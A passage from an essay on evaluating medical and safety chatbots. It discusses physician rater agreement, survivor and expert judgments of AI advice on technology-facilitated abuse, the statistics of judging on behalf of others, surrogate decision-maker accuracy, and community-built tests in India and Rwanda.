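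The physicians agreed in more than three quarters of cases, which is only about 13 percentage points better than chance. They marked "met" 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). An LLM can agree with physicians as well as they agree with one another. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a model's marks scored 0.698 against the physicians', on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another.

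Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for causes of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous in some other fixable way, compared with 13% where there was no such uncertainty and 13% where the medicine itself was uncertain. This fits the idea that someone who knows the patient's circumstances could help physicians agree. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remained unexplained. Some of it may be because individual physicians are inconsistent, but the data can't show this because no physician marked the same case twice.

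OpenAI lists differences in risk tolerance and communication style among the likely causes of disagreement between physicians, and neither concerns medical facts. When physicians differ over how much risk is acceptable, their average rating reflects the typical physician's tolerance for risk, which may not match the patient's.

More specific questions can improve agreement between raters. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) replaced rating scales with specific yes-or-no questions, and agreement rose. When questions irrelevant to the answer were removed, both experts and non-experts took about half as long. So a poor result from any group of raters could partly reflect a vague question. But agreement between raters doesn't show that patients care about the criterion being rated.

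HealthBench has the same limitation, because its agreement figures measure only whether physicians applied a criterion in the same way, not whether it was the right criterion. When a rubric requires an answer to be clear, a physician or an LLM decides whether it is. Many of the patients were simulated, so nobody could ask them whether they understood the advice or could afford to follow it. *GAPS* (2025) criticises the rubrics on medical grounds too, because physicians set the weights without a transparent rationale or a formal link to the strength of the evidence.

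The successor, HealthBench Professional, uses more realistic material but covers different users. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations that physicians had with a chatbot. The physicians were asking their own professional questions, so they are both the domain experts and the end users. This makes their ratings more convincing for this test but provides little evidence about answers for patients. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the scoring also adjusts for answer length, which can influence automated marks. The adjustment can stop a model from gaining points by padding, but it doesn't measure how much a frightened person is able to read.

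### Experts and survivors on advice about abuse

A study of technology-facilitated abuse shows in more detail what experts and users each notice. This abuse includes tracking a partner's phone, reading their messages through a shared account and posting intimate pictures of them. Ordinary security advice can be dangerous for victims, because an abuser who discovers a changed password may retaliate.

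Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, gathered 1,183 questions from research papers, Reddit and Quora, kept the 385 that met their criteria, and sampled 193 of those to cover 17 types of abuse and 28 means of carrying it out. They put the sampled questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots designed for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Developers have since released much better models, so the error rates are out of date, but the differences between the judges are still informative.

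Two researchers scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, using about three authoritative sources per question. They scored all of GPT-4o's answers but only 49 from each of the other systems, because the same kinds of error kept recurring. On a trial set of 30 answers, they agreed well on completeness and safety (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 and 0.73).

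The researchers did not score actionability (whether a person could act on the advice) themselves, because they thought only people who had experienced this abuse could judge it. They recruited 114 survivors through an online panel. Each rated five answers for how confident they would feel about following the advice and how difficult it would be.

The main results exclude 54 questions that might have come from abusers. The researchers found fault with more than four fifths of the remaining answers; the paper gives both 81% and 86%. Many of the faults were ones that a layperson could hardly have spotted:

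- In 21 cases, an answer recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, against problems it does not solve, such as spyware already on a phone.
- In 49 cases, an answer failed to mention that spyware can survive a factory reset.
- In 88 cases, an answer lacked a warning about tipping off the abuser while collecting evidence.

The survivors noticed other problems. They described answers as overwhelming 71 times, and 41 of those comments were about Ruth, which gave one person a 692-word reply. They mentioned money 43 times. When GPT-4o made the technically sound suggestion of getting a separate phone plan, one survivor pointed out that this would be difficult "when my spouse is paying the bills".

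Both groups worried about escalation. The researchers recorded 80 cases in which an answer should have warned that a change could provoke the abuser, and survivors raised the fear of retaliation 72 times.

The researchers and survivors disagreed most about Aimee. The researchers judged 74% of its answers unsafe, the highest share of the four systems, while survivors gave it the highest average confidence, 2.35 out of 3. Its lead in confidence over Claude and GPT-4o was small enough to be chance, but survivors did not rate it lower for the dangers that the researchers saw. Survivors also did not give higher ratings to answers that the researchers considered perfect, though this evidence is weak because there were only 22 such answers.

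The survivors also disagreed a good deal with one another, perhaps because their circumstances differed. They rated answers to other people's questions, so we don't know from this study how the people who asked would have rated those answers. Someone who left an abusive partner years ago knows a lot that a security researcher doesn't, but may not know what is possible for someone who still lives with one.

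Support workers were not a separate group of raters, although some of their knowledge probably influenced the ratings through the researchers. Two of the researchers were trained in advocacy for abuse survivors and worked directly with them. The team also drew on its experience in clinics that help survivors with technology, for example when it rejected static on a phone line as a reliable sign of spyware. The expert scores combine technical expertise with an intermediary's experience, and we can't separate the two. A caseworker without technical training might have foreseen the problem with the phone bill but missed the one with the VPN.

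A later study, *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026), came closer to using support workers as judges. The researchers put 50 questions to five systems, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers with computer science backgrounds found damaging guidance in 19.6% of the 250 answers, such as advice to reset a phone without first considering evidence or the risk of escalation. Three other coders, two of them with social work backgrounds and experience in victim advocacy, judged how well the answers supported the victim.

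The social work coders noticed that answers often pointed to educational material when a victim might have needed a hotline, a shelter or a lawyer. The team also flagged an answer that partly blamed a victim for not protecting her privacy. A purely technical check could easily miss these problems. The coders agreed fairly well about referrals but less well about whether advice took account of risk. Their agreement about risk was 0.27 on one standard measure and 0.71 on another that is less sensitive to some labels being much more common than others. Tabassum and colleagues did not ask survivors to rate the answers, so we don't know whether survivors would have objected to the same things.

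## How accurately can one person judge for another?

When a health worker tells a developer that an answer about fasting would suit the women she visits, she is making an estimate that a researcher could check by asking the women. So we can ask how far off she is likely to be, and how many women the developer would have to ask directly to get an equally accurate estimate.

People who label data for AI systems either report their own judgement of an item, which is called direct annotation, or estimate how another person or group would judge it, which is called perspective-taking. A woman who says "I could use this answer" is doing direct annotation, and a health worker who says "about half of my families could" is doing perspective-taking. The developer wants to know what share of all such women would find the answer usable, which neither the woman nor the health worker can observe.

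### The error in an average

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, treat perspective-taking as a problem of estimating this share, and they give a formula for how far off a panel of judges will be. Call the true share T. Each judge's estimate is then

T + μ + r

Here μ is the bias that the judges have in common, and r is the rest of a judge's error, which averages zero over all possible judges and has variance V. Suppose a developer takes the average of k judges. The mean squared error is the squared gap between that average and T, averaged over all the panels the developer might have recruited:

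mean squared error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

The first term, μ², comes from the shared bias. If health workers typically underestimate the share by ten percentage points, perhaps because they all had the same training, asking more workers won't reduce this term.

In the second term, γ is the correlation between the errors of two judges on the same panel. Five workers from one clinic may all remember the same woman who fainted last year and err in the same direction because of it, whereas the errors of five workers from different districts would vary in direction. Shared errors don't cancel, so γV also stays the same however many people the developer asks. Only the last term, (1 − γ)V/k, shrinks as the panel grows.

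The second and third terms add up to the variance of an average of k correlated errors. If each error has variance V and each pair of errors has covariance γV, the variance of their sum is kV + k(k − 1)γV. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average, γV + (1 − γ)V/k.

### Health workers against clients: a worked example

Suppose that 60% of a clinic's clients would find a certain answer usable. All the numbers in this example are invented.

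Suppose the developer asks k randomly chosen clients and scores each reply 1 for yes or 0 for no. The replies are independent and have no shared bias, so μ and γ are both zero. Each reply has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the average of k replies has an error of 0.24/k.

Now suppose health workers estimate the percentage instead, with μ = −0.10, V = 0.04 and γ = 0.3. One worker's estimate has an error of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.050, about the same as asking five clients. With five workers, the error falls to 0.0276. Adding more workers can't bring it below 0.01 + 0.012 = 0.022, and asking eleven clients gives a smaller error than that.

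In many places, though, a developer can't draw clients at random. Perhaps only younger women with their own phones respond. They want something different, and only 40% of them find the answer usable. Their replies vary just as much, but there is a bias of −0.20, so the error is 0.04 + 0.24/k. Five health workers give a smaller error than any number of these clients, and even two would be enough, with an error of 0.036.

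| Number asked | Random clients | Health workers | Atypical clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.280 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| 11 | 0.0218 | 0.0245 | 0.062 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.022 | 0.040 |

One health worker's estimate is more accurate than one client's answer because a client can report only on herself, and her yes counts as 100%. The worker loses this advantage if the developer only lets her click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. With these numbers, her estimates centre on 50%, so she would click thumbs-up about half the time, and her error would rise to 0.26, slightly worse than a single client's. A developer who wants to use what she knows about many families should ask her for a percentage.

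The results also depend heavily on the bias. If health workers' estimates were 20 points too low instead of 10, asking one health worker would be only as accurate as asking three random clients, and asking five clients would be more accurate than asking any number of health workers. Nobody seems to have measured μ, V and γ for health workers judging chatbot answers, so we don't know which of these cases is closer to the truth.

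### Measured errors on toxic comments

Amin and colleagues measured such errors for a different task, predicting how many women or men would find an online comment toxic. They used 120 comments that an earlier team had collected. At least 50 women and 50 men had said whether they personally found each comment toxic, and the share who said yes served as the ground truth. A different group of people, all crowdworkers who do small paid tasks online, then estimated what percentage of women, or of men, would call the comment toxic. Amin and colleagues added non-binary participants and put the same question to a range of LLMs.

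A single estimate from any of the three OpenAI models in the main comparison had a lower error than one person's estimate, for women, men and non-binary people. The human judges tended to underestimate how many people would find a comment toxic. Averaging more of their estimates reduced the error at first, but the improvement then levelled off, as the formula predicts when judges share errors.

Amin and colleagues also compared the models with direct annotation. A single model estimate of what women thought was about as accurate as the average of labels from three to five women, which is roughly as many labels as a typical project collects. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) recommended five ratings per comment as the best balance between cost and accuracy, but warned that no combined label would fit every group.

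Who was judging whom made a difference as well. In-group annotators share specified traits with the people whose judgement the researcher wants, and out-group annotators don't. Out-group estimates were worse, especially when women predicted what men would say. Amin and colleagues explain this by splitting the bias μ into two parts. A judge may have the wrong mix of people in mind, and may also read the item through her own norms. If the two parts are a and b, then

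μ² = a² + b² + 2ab

When both errors have the same sign, the last term makes the squared bias larger than the sum of their squares. For example, a health worker might mostly picture the women who struggle to read (a = −0.05) and also dislike long answers herself (b = −0.05). The squares of the two errors add up to 0.005, but the square of their sum is 0.01, which is the whole squared bias in the worked example. The experiment didn't measure a and b separately, so the pattern is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

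### Where people still beat models

These results suggest that a developer who only wants the average opinion of a large, familiar group might as well ask a model. The models generally did worse on smaller, more specific groups. Amin and colleagues tested this on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that more than 100 people had each rated for safety. Errors rose as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But for several models, errors fell when the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men with no more than a high school education, possibly because the training data contain a lot of writing by these men.

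A judge can also get a low error by knowing how toxic a comment is in general, without knowing anything about the group. So Amin and colleagues checked whether judges could tell which comments two groups would rate differently. People and the best models did about equally well at this for women and men. For men and non-binary people, the correlation between predicted and actual differences was 0.31 for in-group human judges, and between 0.05 and 0.08 for several of the models. Even 0.31 is modest, and the ground truth for non-binary people was less reliable, since only about 15 of them had labelled each comment.

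This is the most encouraging result in the study for the use of intermediaries. Women with low blood pressure who keep the Shivratri fast in one district are a very specific group, and a model's training data probably contains little of what they think. A health worker's advantage may be knowing how they differ from everyone else. However, the human judges in this study belonged to the groups they judged for, and a health worker often doesn't belong to the group she serves.

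Some models also got worse when they reasoned step by step before answering. For a comment that called men trash, Qwen3 32B reasoned that fewer non-binary people would mind because they were not the target. It estimated that 42% would mind, but the true figure was 89%. Amin and colleagues found that the models tended to switch from estimating what people would say to applying a definition of toxicity. Experts might do the same when they judge whether an answer is "clear" to patients. This is worth checking because the HealthBench rubrics rely on physicians for such judgements.

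### Judges who agree with one another

Political comments are a harder test because the people judging may dislike the people they are judging for. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) introduced vicarious annotation, in which people say whether a comment offends them and then predict whether it would offend people with other political views. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, analysed the resulting labels for 2,338 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC.

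Independents predicted best, matching Democrats' own reactions more closely than Republicans did and Republicans' reactions more closely than Democrats did. Unlike intermediaries, though, they have no special contact with the two groups they stand between, and their predictions were not very good. When Pandita and colleagues compared the majority verdict of Independents predicting for Republicans with the Republicans' own majority verdict, agreement was 0.354 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The majority of all non-Republicans, who were giving their own opinions, agreed with Republicans slightly more, at 0.394. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a bigger group has a steadier majority, but they give little sign that trying to think like a Republican helped.

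Republicans also agreed with one another more about what would offend Democrats than about what offended them personally. They seem to have shared a picture of Democrats, which would make them agree whether or not it was accurate. If a panel of five health workers all tell a developer the same thing, their agreement shows only that their judgments vary little from person to person, and their estimates could all be ten points too low.

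### Labels from experts, students and the crowd

Developers often skip perspective-taking. They collect one group's own opinions and assume that these will do for another group. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 304 online debate arguments that experts, students and crowdworkers had all rated for quality from 1 to 3. They calculated how far a hypothetical model that exactly reproduced one group's average ratings would be from another group's.

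For overall quality, the gap was 0.69 points between experts and students, 0.48 between students and crowdworkers, and 0.43 between experts and crowdworkers. These gaps are large for a scale that spans only two points. Better training wouldn't shrink them, since the imaginary model already made no mistakes.

The students' ratings did not fall between the crowd's and the experts', although the students had more relevant education than the crowd and less expertise than the experts. The experts' ratings followed the same general trend as the crowd's, but the students' ratings bore almost no relation to either. We therefore can't assume that a health worker's opinion lies between a physician's and a patient's just because her training does.

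Much of this disagreement existed within the groups too. Although the experts had developed the rating scheme themselves, their agreement with one another was only 0.44 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Students reached 0.23 and crowdworkers 0.14. Romberg and colleagues compared the three groups but did not ask the students to predict the crowdworkers' ratings. The students might have come closer to those ratings if they had been asked to predict them.

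### Reading one person's feelings

The judgments discussed so far were about a group's average. Judging for one person is harder. Someone who knows only that 60% of clients find an answer usable does best by guessing "usable" for every client, and will be wrong 40% of the time. To do better, they need to know something about the individual client.

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can identify an author's emotions from a short text. They collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who labelled each of their own posts with the emotions it expressed, from a list of 27, or as neutral. For each post, six strangers then tried to identify the author's emotions. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these. Five LLMs from 2024 or earlier did the same task.

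Li and colleagues scored the judges with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the judge's labels that the author had also chosen) and recall (the share of the author's labels that the judge found).

| Judges | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group people | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Out-group people | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| LLMs | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Judges who shared the author's background (in-group judges) were slightly more accurate, and the difference was statistically significant. The models did better overall because they identified more of the authors' emotions, but the emotions they named were no more likely to be correct than those named by in-group judges. In-group judges did at least as well as the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. Telling the models about the author's background improved their labels only marginally.

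None of these judges had ever met the author. A health worker who has visited a family for years knows far more about them than the text of a question contains, so the scores probably underestimate how well she could interpret a message from someone she knows. The scores are a better guide to how well health workers hired by a developer would rate anonymous chat logs, where they would have only the text and their general experience to go on.

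### Relatives, doctors and the patient's choice

Medicine has the longest record of testing how accurately people judge for someone they know well. When a patient can't make decisions and left no instructions, most American states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative. The surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment.

To test surrogates, researchers describe a situation, such as a coma after a stroke, to a patient who can still make decisions, and ask which treatments the patient would want. They separately ask the relative acting as surrogate to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of these studies, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*. Across 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients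 and surrogates, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those assigned by law. Several studies found that physicians were less accurate than surrogates.

So knowing the patient seems to help more than knowing medicine, at least for predicting what the patient wants. It doesn't help very much, though. Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a crude rule drawn from surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. The rule takes no account of who the patient is. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

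A relative can score a high percentage while knowing almost nothing specific about the patient. A later stroke study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs about four decisions and found 76.5% agreement overall. On whether to take a clot-dissolving drug or have no treatment, the relatives were right 96% of the time, but 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" every time would have been more accurate. Always guessing the more popular answer would also have beaten the relatives on two other decisions, by 90.5% to 87% and by 78.5% to 74%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was never above 0.18.

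A developer who tests how well health workers judge for their clients could easily mistake a high score for knowledge of those clients. If 90% of clients like an answer, a worker who says that every client likes every answer will look accurate. Answers on which clients differ show whether she knows her clients.

### What makes a surrogate more accurate

Evidence is mixed on whether relatives judge more accurately after talking to the patient about treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues reported that such discussions made no difference. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed studies that used scenarios of dementia or other loss of mental capacity, and found a median accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. In one study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.9 times as high when the patient had talked about end-of-life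 care in detail. In another, of 2,750 pairs, discussion made surrogates less likely to say they were unsure but no less likely to be wrong.

The study of 300 pairs also found that surrogates who had experience of life-sustaining treatment were less accurate, with odds of being right 0.41 times those of other surrogates. We don't know why, but they may have been thinking of what they saw happen to someone else, or of what they would now want for themselves. This counts against the assumption that experience with a problem makes someone a better judge of what others want done about it. A health worker who has watched a woman collapse during a fast could likewise misjudge what other women want.

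In a very small experiment that Clayton and colleagues include, all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with 33% of those who heard only a description. The experiment had only 14 pairs, so the size of the effect is unreliable, but the result suggests that some errors occur because the two people imagine different situations. A developer could reduce such errors by showing health workers the same chatbot answer, on the same small phone screen, that the client would see.

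Judges may also know what matters to someone without knowing how much. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over to rate how important 11 end-of-life wishes would be to their partners, on a four-point scale from "very important" to "not important". On average, respondents matched their partner's exact answer for 5.1 of the 11 wishes and correctly judged whether a wish was important or unimportant for 8.6. One study in Clayton and colleagues' review found that surrogates generally knew which values mattered to the patient but underestimated the importance of 16 out of 24.

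A health worker surely knows that the woman with low blood pressure cares about the fast, but the medical evidence suggests that the worker could still badly underestimate how much it matters to her.

Confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy. More than 80% of the people Meier and colleagues studied thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well, yet the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81% depending on the wish. Most people were too sure, but the more confident respondents were somewhat more accurate, so a developer shouldn't ignore how sure someone is.

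Hardly any of the judges in these studies were frontline intermediaries. A health worker who knows forty families moderately well might be worse than a spouse at predicting one woman's choice but better at estimating how many women would make it, because a spouse has little reason to know the average. The studies of spouses test only how well they predict one person's choice.

### Predictions from data

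In medicine too, models now rival people at predicting what someone else wants. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* describes three models trained on survey data from 1,811 Swiss people. One used only demographic facts, another used information that hospital records are likely to contain, and the third added details of people's own preferences. According to TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, the system predicted wishes about cardiac arrest at least as well as relatives did. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) puts its best accuracy at 70.6%.

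Earp and colleagues want to train a language model on a patient's own writing and records, partly because critics object that predicting from demographics doesn't respect the patient as an individual. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies with a dilemma. If the patient's writing shows what they wanted, relatives and doctors can read it themselves, with its context. If it doesn't, the model will at best predict what similar people want and present this as the patient's own view.

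I think much the same dilemma applies to a health worker, although in her case the first half has less force.

Most of what a frontline intermediary knows about a family is unwritten, so a developer can't simply read it. But when a stranger asks her a question, she, like a model, has to rely on what similar people want, and a model may know that better than she does.

Doctors can rarely check a prediction of what a patient in a coma would want, so nearly all of this research relies on hypothetical choices. Developers can usually check health workers' predictions by finding some of the women who are the workers' clients and asking them. Even a small random sample would show whether a panel of health workers is biased, and in which direction.

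### Average opinion and welfare

All these comparisons treat people's stated opinion as the truth, so a judge who is trying to do what is best for someone will look inaccurate whenever that differs from the person's stated opinion. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 5 of 26 experienced surrogates said they would not use a preference predictor because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review that found better accuracy when researchers specifically told relatives to predict the patient's choice. Some of the 32% of wrong predictions may therefore come from people who chose what they thought was best for the patient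 instead of predicting what the patient would choose.

A health worker needs equally clear instructions. If a developer asks whether an answer is "good for your clients", she may reject one that cheerfully approves of fasting, even though she knows most of the women would like it. Under the formula, her rejection would count as bias. In the Bangalore study of antibiotics for colds, someone who perfectly predicted the preferences of people without a degree would have told the developer to build the over-prescribing chatbot.

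T in the formula doesn't have to be an opinion. It could be the share of women who would still endorse the answer after the festival, or the share who would get through the day without fainting if they followed it. But the clients would then lose their special position, because a woman who says beforehand that she will be fine is making a prediction, just as her health worker and her physician are. Women who badly want to fast may all be too optimistic, and asking more of them would not remove that shared bias from their average.

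## What happened when health workers and community groups shaped AI tests?

Several teams have used health workers or community groups to build and test chatbots, even without measurements of how well health workers judge on their clients' behalf. Some teams asked them for test questions, some for the criteria of a good answer, and some for answers or scores. The type of input matters because a health worker could provide excellent questions but poor answers.

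### Samiksha: topics and criteria from community groups

Samiksha, the Indian test that includes the fasting question, began with five civil-society organisations that work in health, four of which had already deployed chatbots. Hamna and colleagues built the test between June and August 2025. They came from Microsoft Research India, from Karya, which recruits people for paid data work, and from the Collective Intelligence Project, which tries to involve the public in evaluating AI.

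The researchers started by interviewing a representative of each organisation about what people ask, what can go wrong, and what a safe and useful reply looks like. They had planned to collect questions paired with ideal answers, but the organisations had little time, and the interviews soon became loose conversations. The researchers drew 15 topics from their notes and merged them into eight themes, such as maternal health, chronic conditions and senior care. They also wrote a few example questions for each theme.

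Karya then recruited 15 data workers, five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Each wrote about 50 questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, for a total of 810. One question was whether a friend was right that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Another was what to do when the older women at home say to breastfeed immediately after birth but the hospital doctors prevent it.

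Three LLMs answered all 810 questions. Twenty-three data workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, scored the answers as "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They also picked the answer they personally preferred from pairs. Two LLM judges did the same tasks.

The community groups influenced the topics much more than the scoring. For example, they wanted models to ask for missing details and consider the family. Hamna and colleagues condensed these wishes into the four criteria above, partly because each model could reply only once. An AI engineer could have come up with the same criteria without talking to anyone. An answer to the fasting question that overlooks the mother-in-law could still get a "yes" on all four. The researchers also gave every model the same word limit, so the scores can't show whether ASHAs prefer shorter answers than patients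 do.

The groups didn't all want the same thing. One valued a reassuring answer even if it was slightly too optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. The researchers had to reconcile these views themselves.

### Why the LLM judges disagreed with people

The LLM judges' scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the human scores, while the two judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other. A correlation of 0.13 means that one set of scores accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. On helpfulness, one judge's correlation with the human scores was 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

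Both judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, but people marked answers down for missing information, subtle errors and poor language. People rated Alibaba's Qwen3 highest, while GPT-4o scored Sarvam-M, an Indian model, highest. Llama 3.1 came last in every ranking. Newer models have since superseded all four, so the ranking is only of historical interest.

Part of the low correlation may be noise. Suppose that a share a of the variation in the human scores reflects real differences between answers and the rest is random, and that b is the same share for an LLM judge. Even if the person and the judge had exactly the same underlying view of every answer, the correlation between their scores would be only

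√(a × b)

If a were 0.3 and b were 0.5, √(ab) would be 0.39, and an observed correlation of 0.13 would correspond to an underlying correlation of about 0.33. We can't make this correction for Samiksha because Hamna and colleagues don't give a figure for how well the human scorers agreed with one another.

The human scorers also may not always have been right when they disagreed with the LLM judges. The data workers said accuracy was hard to assess, which is unsurprising for medical answers. They were more confident about clarity and relevance, where a native Malayalam speaker probably does notice things that a model misses. Hamna and colleagues concluded that LLM judges can't replace human scorers in settings like this one. That follows if the human scores are the ground truth, which is plausible for clarity but doubtful for accuracy.

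In *Samiksha*, a larger version of the test, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues consulted 14 civil-society organisations and collected more than 23,000 questions in 11 languages on health, law, education and finance. They tested 17 models with 150,000 human ratings and again found large differences between people's ratings and those of LLM judges. Adjusting the judges to match human preferences made them more reliable, but they remained limited in the multilingual setting.

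### Who spoke for users in Samiksha?

Hamna and colleagues describe the data workers as representative end users. The 15 who wrote the questions were aged 19 to 36, 14 had been to university, and all regularly used AI chatbots. They can speak for people like themselves, but many of the people these civil-society organisations serve are poor or live in villages, and none of the writers was over 36, although the test covers senior care. One example question on senior care is about a father who won't stop eating salty snacks although his doctor told him to cut down on salt, and the father himself might have asked something quite different.

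The examples also affected what people wrote. After seeing one about snakebite, data workers wrote several questions about rat bites, and an example about avoiding mango and jackfruit in pregnancy may have led someone to ask about papaya leaves. Coordinators sent back questions that sounded generic or like a textbook. The final set had fewer urgent questions than people ask in practice.

Two of the organisations had shared real questions from their chatbots, and the data workers translated 260 chatbot questions into each language. Many came from the middle of a conversation and made little sense alone ("Tell me about implants"), so Hamna and colleagues left them out of the scoring. That was reasonable, but they therefore tested the models on well-formed invented questions rather than the ones people actually type, which Taylor would call compromised questions.

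It is also unclear how much the interviewees knew about frontline work. Each organisation chose its own representative, and a manager, much like the former field staff in Keil and Carmel's study, may know little about what happens on a home visit. The representatives stressed that their observations were no substitute for asking users.

Samiksha shows that a small team can turn a few hours of interviews into a test. The main gap is that Hamna and colleagues didn't compare their criteria with any written by users alone or physicians alone, so we can't tell whether the interviews made the test better.

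The larger version addressed some of these problems. Bhat and colleagues held workshops with the organisations about the scoring criteria and added criteria for trustworthiness and local knowledge. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives an example of what such criteria might catch. A woman writes, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her and that she wants to be safe but doesn't want to send him to jail. The chatbot replies in English, citing the domestic violence law and telling her how to complain to an official or apply to a magistrate.

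The answer cites a real law and gives usable advice, but it doesn't address her wish to keep her husband out of jail. One alternative reply, informed by a helpline counsellor's experience, offers her the chance to talk to a counsellor first and gives her a confidential number. Another, informed by legal organisations, explains that a court can order her husband not to hurt her and that this is different from sending him to jail. The second is especially good because it requires both a lawyer's knowledge of the options and an understanding of why she hesitates. These replies are illustrations, though, and the Collective Intelligence Project doesn't report asking women in this situation which they would prefer. It says experts' judgments agreed with community scorers' but gives no figures.

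### Questions from Rwandan health workers

Frontline workers had a more direct part in a Rwandan test. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 community health workers in four districts. They asked each worker to record at least 60 questions over three weeks, based on the patients the worker typically saw. The workers spoke in Kinyarwanda into a phone app. They each received a smartphone and travel costs but no pay for their time.

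The researchers trained the health workers to describe each case in a fixed order: how the patient presented, the relevant history, what the worker thought was going on, what she did, and what she wanted to ask a clinician. In this form, the question about fasting with low blood pressure would include the woman's age, her medicines and what the health worker had already told her.

The workers submitted 7,143 questions. Nurses listened to them and rejected 1,534, or about 21%, because they didn't follow the format, lacked information a clinician would need, or were inaudible. The nurses sorted the remaining 5,609 by topic. The largest category was "other", with 1,613 questions, ahead of malaria with 1,133. The categories followed the government's list of health workers' duties, so the size of "other" might mean that workers meet many problems the list doesn't cover well. A physician who wrote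 test questions from that list would probably have missed some of these problems.

Five LLMs, 14 general practitioners and six senior nurses then answered the questions. Six senior doctors scored a random sample of 524 question-answer pairs from 1 to 5 on 11 metrics, including agreement with medical consensus, possible harm and understanding of the local context. The researchers dropped 18 pairs on which the doctors couldn't resolve their disagreements. Google's Gemini-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest average scores, at 4.49 and 4.48. Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points, and every model outscored the local clinicians on every metric. Newer models have replaced all five, so the gap would probably be larger today.

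These results provide much more evidence about the models than about the health workers' judgment, because the workers only supplied the questions. They didn't write or score the answers, or judge whether they could use them. The study therefore supports using health workers as a source of questions, but doesn't show whether they would be good at writing or judging answers.

Having the health workers score the answers might have changed the result. The doctors who did the scoring seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers to the clinicians' short ones. The clinicians scored higher for leaving out irrelevant material (about 4.0) than for including everything important (about 3.3). If Samiksha's civil-society staff were right that health workers like concise answers, the workers might have given the clinicians higher scores. But some ASHAs in Rajasthan complained that their supervisors'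 answers were too short. One said "ma'am only tells me the main point" and preferred the detail she got from a chatbot.

The screening has a drawback too. Rutunda and colleagues trained workers to ask complete questions and then removed most of the incomplete ones. This made for a fair test of medical knowledge, but a chatbot in daily use will also get incomplete questions, and the first thing the Indian organisations wanted was for it to ask for the missing details.

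Rutunda and colleagues also didn't ask physicians or patients to write a comparison set of questions, so we don't know how much of the material only health workers could have supplied. A researcher could easily check this by asking 20 physicians and 20 patients for the same number of questions each, mixing these with the health workers' questions, and counting the topics that only one group raised.

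Scoring was the expensive part, at $9.17 per assessment. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, and Rutunda and colleagues estimated that checking one answer per worker per working day would cost more than $13 million a year, even if the cost per assessment fell by 90%. They therefore want automated scoring, and a follow-up in Rwanda has since tested LLM judges.

### Sorting questions into piles

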